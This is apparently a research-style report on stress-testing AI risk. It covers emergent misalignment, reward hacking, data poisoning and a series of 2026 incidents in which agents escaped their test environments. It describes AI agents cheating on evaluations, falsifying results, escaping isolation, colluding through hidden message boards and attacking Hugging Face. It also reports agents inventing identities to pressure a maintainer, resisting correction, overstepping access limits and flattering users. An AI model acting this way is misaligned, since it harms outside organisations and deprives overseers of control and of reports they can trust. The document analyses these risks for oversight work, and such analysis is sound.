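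A stress scenario also needs to move each factor in the harmful direction, but for cheating that direction is unclear, because a fall in the measured rate could mean that a model had become safer or more dangerous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If a future model cheated much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model might have learned to hide its cheating.

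METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tendencies that nobody listed

Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at a particular job. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that this can change behaviour unrelated to the job. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code.

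On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave them about 6% of the time.

The flawed code alone did not cause the change. In a control experiment, the user asked for the same flawed code to teach a computer security class, and a model trained on these examples did not become broadly hostile. In another version, the model gave hostile answers only when the question contained a particular marker, so an evaluator who did not know the marker would have found almost nothing wrong.

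A designer using the nine factors in the expert judgement section could have given the flawed-code model and the classroom model the same values for capability, tools and attackers' access. Their values for propensity would have differed only if someone had thought to ask models trained to write code about enslaving humans.

The experiment is limited because the researchers chose the training examples for their flaws, and most of the bad behaviour was unpleasant text, far from a catastrophe. But in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. They showed a model documents describing how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks it could pass that way. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of tests. When the researchers told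 the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

AISI came across an unlisted tendency by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models in July 2026 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with live internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations:

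| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people and used their identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

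AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and did not expect them to use it against outsiders. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Errors in some instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. These errors are only part of the explanation, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

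The table suggests that the models differ, but 9 out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the nine runs are not independent evidence. AISI also cannot yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

### The same model in every copy

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so customers who believe they have bought separate assistants may all have assistants with the same defect. The hypothetical flaw in the previous section showed how much a shared defect can increase the risk of a very large loss.

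Such a defect could arise through data poisoning, which means planting documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden fault. In October 2025, AISI reported testing this with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). About 250 planted documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

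Researchers needed only 250 bad documents to plant a fault in the largest model, about 0.00016% of its training text. Many people would have expected it to need far more than the smallest model, because it had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. A scenario designer might have assumed that poisoning depends on the share of training data an attacker controls, and started the adverse setting at 1%. However, the fault was harmless, and the result may not hold for more complicated behaviour or for the much larger models that companies sell.

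Copies can also share a tendency that appears only in certain circumstances. After the events of July, AISI simulated a difficult security test to see whether other models would attack targets outside the test's scope. In the simulation, internet access seemed to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so the agents could not reach any real system.

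Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's finding that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack in any run. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noticing that the reply was probably automated.

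OpenAI's system card reports a lower figure from AISI's tests, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. The card also reports that the attacks fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%, when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

These tests ran without OpenAI's cyber filters. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, which AISI regards as the main limitation of the results. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, the danger to real systems would be much smaller. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they attacked.

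The effect of the instructions matters for a stress scenario because companies often copy each other's instructions. Suppose 100 companies each give Astra one difficult security task, with the attack rates from the simulation, and half of the available instructions mention the internet. If the companies choose their instructions independently, about six of them should see an attack. If they all use the same supplier's template, the number will be either around 12 or most likely zero, depending on which kind of template it is. The average is the same in both cases, but a supervisor who assumed that the companies were independent would not prepare for 12 attacks at once.

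### Agents that find one another

Evaluators usually test one agent at a time. In the July runs, a Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. AISI found that later agents discovered and used these, although nobody had set the agents up as a team.

In July, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then designed tests to measure how readily its models would act improperly. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. Both models, Sol and Astra, nearly always found the board. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

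OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work. The test also excludes agents that belong to the same user and run in the same software, although OpenAI had noticed such agents communicating.

Even a modest willingness to follow other agents could greatly change a stress scenario. If 1,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack independently, one will attack on average. If the first attacker also leaves instructions that half of the others find and follow, around 500 agents will take part in any attack. The chance that an attack starts is still about 63%, but the average number of attackers rises from one to more than 300. An evaluator who tested the agents separately would measure a 0.1% chance of attack per agent in both cases.

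### Can propensity be one more factor?

A defender of stress scenarios could answer much of this by adding propensity to the list of factors, as the expert judgement section did. The designer would measure how often a model does harmful things without being asked, then double or triple the rate in the adverse scenario. This is certainly better than leaving propensity out. But it assumes that one number can describe how a model behaves in different situations, and the tests of Sol and Astra make that hard to believe:

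| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack outside the scope of AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked an off-limits target that OpenAI had planted | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified labels in Apollo's simulated research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |

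The average of the five rates is 43% for Sol and 10% for Astra. A supervisor who used the average would conclude that Astra was about four times safer and overlook the one test in which it was almost five times worse.

The first two rows rank the models in opposite order, even though both tests involved hard security tasks and a tempting target outside the rules. In a ranking based only on these two tests, Sol would be the more dangerous model if OpenAI's test had more than about 29% of the weight, and Astra would be if that test had less. The right weights depend on which situations the models will encounter in use, which nobody knows.

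OpenAI says that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general when training Astra, but did not train it on tasks designed to match its planted-target test. The effect of those penalties may have carried over better to OpenAI's test than to AISI's. OpenAI cautions that the 0% result covers only two planted targets and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

Capability is easier to reduce to a number, as long as the model does not cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a well-protected simulated network that AISI built. Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A designer can still reasonably conclude from these runs that Astra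 is better than Sol at such attacks, but can't tell from them which model is more likely to attack when nobody asks it to.

A more careful designer could treat propensity as a function of the situation. If situation c makes up a share s(c) of a model's work and the model misbehaves there at a rate r(c), then

overall rate = sum of s(c) × r(c) over all situations

A stress scenario could then make the dangerous situations more common, for example by assuming that more customers write vague instructions. If 10% of tasks have vague instructions with a 12% attack rate, and the rest have clear instructions with a 0.4% rate, the overall rate is about 1.6%. If vague instructions rise to half of all tasks, the overall rate rises to 6.2%, which makes the scenario severe, and its designer can explain exactly what went wrong.

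Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) have begun to measure such effects in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 features of a model's surroundings across 23 models and 11 test environments, and estimated how much each feature changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. The six strategic features and the six non-strategic ones explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. A designer who considered only the strategic features, the ones a scheming model would care about, would therefore miss roughly half of what the experiment could explain.

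Testing every combination of the 12 features would be impractical. Even with only two settings each, they make 4,096 combinations. Measuring an attack rate as low as 0.4% in one of them takes hundreds of runs, and 500 runs without an attack would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%. The designer would have to assume that most features have separate effects that combine by a simple rule, and that assumption could hide a particularly bad combination.

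The shares s(c) are no easier to find. AISI acknowledges that when researchers find bad behaviour by searching for it, its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear. A worrying action may also have an innocent explanation, such as conflicting instructions. The rates apply to only one version of a model, so a supervisor can't use the September measurements of Astra to determine how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves.

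Propensity measured this way can be useful for behaviour that somebody has already seen. AISI built its simulation from earlier incidents, and it revealed a difference between Astra and Sol that OpenAI's tests had not shown. AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent open problem. The designer has neither a rate nor a situation to put in the formula for such failures.

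### Does a reverse test need to know the cause?

A reverse stress test starts from a bad outcome, so its defenders can argue that the cause matters less. A bank's capital, for example, can absorb losses from any source. By the same reasoning, a software project should ask how it would stop malicious code, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The July incident gives this argument some support, because the maintainer who rejected the agent's code did not need to know why Mythos 5 had written it. Such a safeguard works against unforeseen causes if every route to the harm has to pass through it and it works equally well whatever happened earlier.

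Many safeguards do not meet these conditions. Suppose a supervisor wants to reduce the chance that malicious code enters an important software project, and considers only criminals who misuse AI. The invented figures below compare two safeguards. Customer checks by AI companies stop 90% of criminals but none of the attacks that an agent begins by itself. Independent code review stops 70% of both:

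| Safeguard | Yearly chance of success, criminals only | Yearly chance of success, criminals and agents acting by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% |
| Customer checks | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Code review | 1.2% | 1.8% |

If the supervisor knows only about attacks by criminals, customer checks look three times as good as code review. Once agents also start attacks, code review is better. The supervisor started from the right outcome but chose the wrong safeguard because the search considered only one cause of that outcome. In July, the agents that attacked outsiders belonged to a user, AISI, that would have passed any customer check because it is a government body.

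Even the effectiveness of code review may depend on what causes the malicious submissions. In AISI's simulations, Astra posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. A reviewer who stops 70% of ordinary malicious submissions might stop fewer when several apparently independent people argue for acceptance. AISI warns that the safety margin was narrow in several of the July cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

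A reverse test also needs someone to think of the outcome. AISI had considered the risk of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier, less capable models, but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. If it had started with the outcome "our own test harms people outside it", it could have limited the agents' access without predicting that an agent would invent identities to deceive a maintainer.

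Knowing the cause can reveal a much easier remedy. In the simulation, clearer instructions reduced Astra's attack rate from 12% to 0.4%. A reverse test based only on the damage would give no reason to rewrite those few lines of text. At the lower rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks could still expect about 40 attacks, so it would also want code review and limits on access.

The cause matters most once the harm has begun. Suppose 25 companies that use the same AI assistant lose data in one week. If the assistant has a hidden flaw, its developer should disable every copy immediately. If criminals have instead become better at attacking all kinds of software, disabling the assistant would not stop the attacks, and it would take away a tool the companies' security teams were using against them.

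## Incidents: what failed when AI agents reached real systems

In the second half of 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of cases in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems or used them without permission. None was a catastrophe, but they provide a check on the factor list, much as bank failures do for supervisors' scenarios. The check is whether a designer would have thought of these cases by considering only what a model can do, what it has access to, how strong the safeguards are and whether anybody intends harm.

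### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

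OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

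Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers.

The agents withheld those answers because they thought OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to a search for solutions.

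Many of the agents cooperated closely. A few assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others.

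An average rate of misbehaviour would have hidden the difference between agents that had found the message board and those that had not. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, for example, about 2.3% of them took part, which is far below the rate among agents that had found the board and above the rate among the rest.

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, as described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

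### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI had considered part of this scenario, since it designed its controls to block unauthorised internet connections. It also knew that the models were capable and that their usual safeguards were off. A designer who assumed that the isolation would fail could have predicted an escape.

Intent would have been a misleading risk factor. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A designer who used SaferAI's loss function and counted only human attackers would have estimated zero harm.

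OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He filed his lawsuit on 16 November, and the court has not yet ruled on these claims.

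If a designer gave each of OpenAI's three conditions a 10% chance and treated them as independent, the combination would have a chance of one in 1,000. But all three were present before the attack, and OpenAI had received several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service, and an internal team notices forbidden access around this time | Agents continue to misuse the service |
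| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to agents that are using the service to exchange messages | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the service | OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | The attack on Hugging Face begins three days later |

By early July, OpenAI could have written a scenario in which agents escaped together, using only events that had already happened. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. Bonta's claim is therefore strong for the escape but weaker for the agents' cooperation, which few people would have predicted before May.

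### What training contributed

An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, caused most of the damage. OpenAI reviewed the model's training runs and found that cheating had become more common and unauthorised communication between agents more serious. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it, which made similar behaviour more likely.

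Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chairs the international safety report, suggested in September that such rewards might have contributed to the attack, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. OpenAI's example supports this explanation but doesn't show how much of the behaviour the rewards account for.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so the research model's training cannot be the whole cause. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the test conditions also mattered, because using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A supervisor who measured this tendency with the commercial setup would have greatly underestimated it for the July test. However, OpenAI devised this experiment after the attack,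 and the same instructions might do less to prevent a different kind of misbehaviour.

### Breaches during other tests

On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations dated back to April, and malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

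In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five known cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left a test environment and reached outside organisations. The developers had assumed that the test's boundary would hold. A scenario in which the boundary failed would have covered these escapes, even if the scenario's designer had not known which setting would be wrong.

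Outside testers can also expose several developers to the same mistake. AISI was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI when some of their agents acted against outsiders, as discussed in the experiments section. Another OpenAI incident involved Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said the AISI and Irregular incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

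Suppose five developers run their own tests, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious configuration error. The chance that all five make one is one in 100,000. If they all use one contractor that copies the same setup to each of them, and that setup has a 10% chance of a serious error, the chance that all five are affected is 10%. The factor list includes shared dependence, but only as the number of vital services that rely on one provider. A scenario designer would also need to include testing companies among the providers.

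On 23 October, Anthropic published a review of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer. The review found the model "very difficult to shift" from the attack once it had begun, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Telling the model it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people did not reliably stop it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

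An operator who noticed the attack would have needed to cut off Mythos 5's access to end it. A designer could easily have assumed that correcting the agent would be enough.

### Ordinary tasks with unauthorised results

Some incidents began with tasks unrelated to hacking. In one, OpenAI asked a model to find public information, and the model entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It did not tell its evaluators what it had done. In another, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online to pay for something it needed. Financiarul reports that the model considered whether it had permission, then justified the payment partly by supposing that somebody would steal the money anyway.

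California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI agents gathered public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere without being asked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that neither this nor the other American cases appeared to disclose non-public data.

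Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. On 18 July, it asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model visited a Philadelphia police site and submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, the Associated Press reports.

These tasks deliberately gave agents access to the live internet, so a designer could not have described the problem as an escape. Some cases also needed little skill, since almost any agent that can use a browser can fill in a form. A scenario that began with a highly capable model and a criminal user would have missed the false tip. A better scenario would begin with an agent doing routine work that acts on a website it was only supposed to read.

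### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A model can also cause harm through conversation alone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the change to training adjustments that together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. One adjustment added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

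OpenAI had assumed that its usual tests would reveal a harmful change. The results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. User approval was a particularly poor safeguard against flattery because people often enjoy it.

A scenario based on dangerous capability, access and criminal intent would not have included this update, but the update changed the behaviour of a product with about 500 million weekly users. If it had led only one user in 100,000 to make a seriously harmful decision, that would have been 5,000 people. OpenAI's central control of the product spread the fault, but it also let the company withdraw the update quickly.

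### Shared and model-specific causes

Most of these incidents had both kinds of cause:

| Incident | Conditions that could affect several models | Cause linked to a particular model or its training |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Impossible tasks, a shared service and disabled safeguards | Great persistence and rewards for cheating |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Misconfigured tests | Not established |
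| Attack on the software maintainer | Open internet access and faulty instructions | Mythos 5's resistance to correction |
| False police tip | Freedom to act on random websites | Not established |
| GPT-4o flattery | One update sent to every user | A new mix of training rewards |

A designer could add most of the entries in the middle column to a stress scenario without knowing which model would misbehave. The entries in the right-hand column are harder to anticipate. For GPT-4o and the research model, some of the evidence was in training records, which outside supervisors do not normally see.

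The factors in the two columns also interact. Impossible tasks were a shared condition, but a model that gave up sooner might have done little harm when given them. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. A supervisor would therefore learn little from doubling the number of impossible tasks in a scenario unless the scenario also included the model's persistence.

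### Counting the incidents

The public counts differ enormously because they count different things:

- OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases when Financiarul reported on it. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later.
- OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyber-attacks.
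- By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
- OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, as Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported.

None of these figures gives a rate, because the developers have not published how many comparable runs had no incident. If 80 losses of control occurred in 10,000 comparable runs, the rate was 0.8%, but if they occurred in ten million, it was 0.0008%. Developers also find more cases when they search more carefully, so a company with a long list may be more honest than one with a short list.

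Almost all the evidence comes from the developers. For the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained results that the agents had falsified.

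OpenAI also set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before and how effective the safeguards were. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says it redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions without the report acknowledging it. The report is fairly good evidence of what happened in July, but it doesn't establish how often such incidents occur.

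The lack of a catastrophe is only mildly reassuring. If 80 independent incidents passed without one, the chance of a catastrophe in each could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Many of these incidents involved related models in the same few months, so they were not independent and provide even less evidence about how future incidents might end.

### Pauses and release decisions

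OpenAI had an incident response plan before July, but it lacked specific rules for agents that broke out of tests or cooperated without permission. On 27 June, the staff on duty relied on their own judgement in deciding to continue. After the attack, OpenAI began to define severity levels, decide who could stop a test and build tools to halt many agents at once.

OpenAI's containment in July was also partly improvised. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The attack scenario in the quantitative section assumed that a developer could disable every copy of a faulty assistant on the same day, but OpenAI needed nine days even though the models were on its own computers.

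One of OpenAI's new rules reverses the choice made in June. Staff who receive a serious alert must normally pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alarm alone would not have been enough, because staff had already received one two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

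The new rule will work only if false alarms are rare. Suppose OpenAI runs a million agents a day. If its monitor wrongly raises a serious alert for one in 100,000, staff will have to investigate ten false alarms a day. At one in 1,000, they will have 1,000 a day and will probably start to ignore them.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it had dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The August halt therefore appears to have been a new decision rather than a result of that pledge.

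OpenAI had clearer rules for dangerous capability. Its Preparedness Framework, which predates the incidents, defines capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber-attacks and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

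The decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra later that month relied more on judgement. Associated Press reports that OpenAI's researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to block releases over such qualitative warnings even if test scores looked good. The delay is consistent with that promise, which left the decision to OpenAI's discretion.

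OpenAI also paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon reports. This condition included nothing outsiders could measure, unlike a bank's minimum capital ratio.

During the pause, OpenAI ran an exercise resembling a reverse stress test, in which teams of agents searched for ways to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

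Such a search can find only the routes that the agents can discover and will reveal. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its product safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

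In November, OpenAI announced a trial that would give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. These organisations are also small, and several developers might need them at the same time. METR's investigation of one incident used about $400,000 of computing credits.
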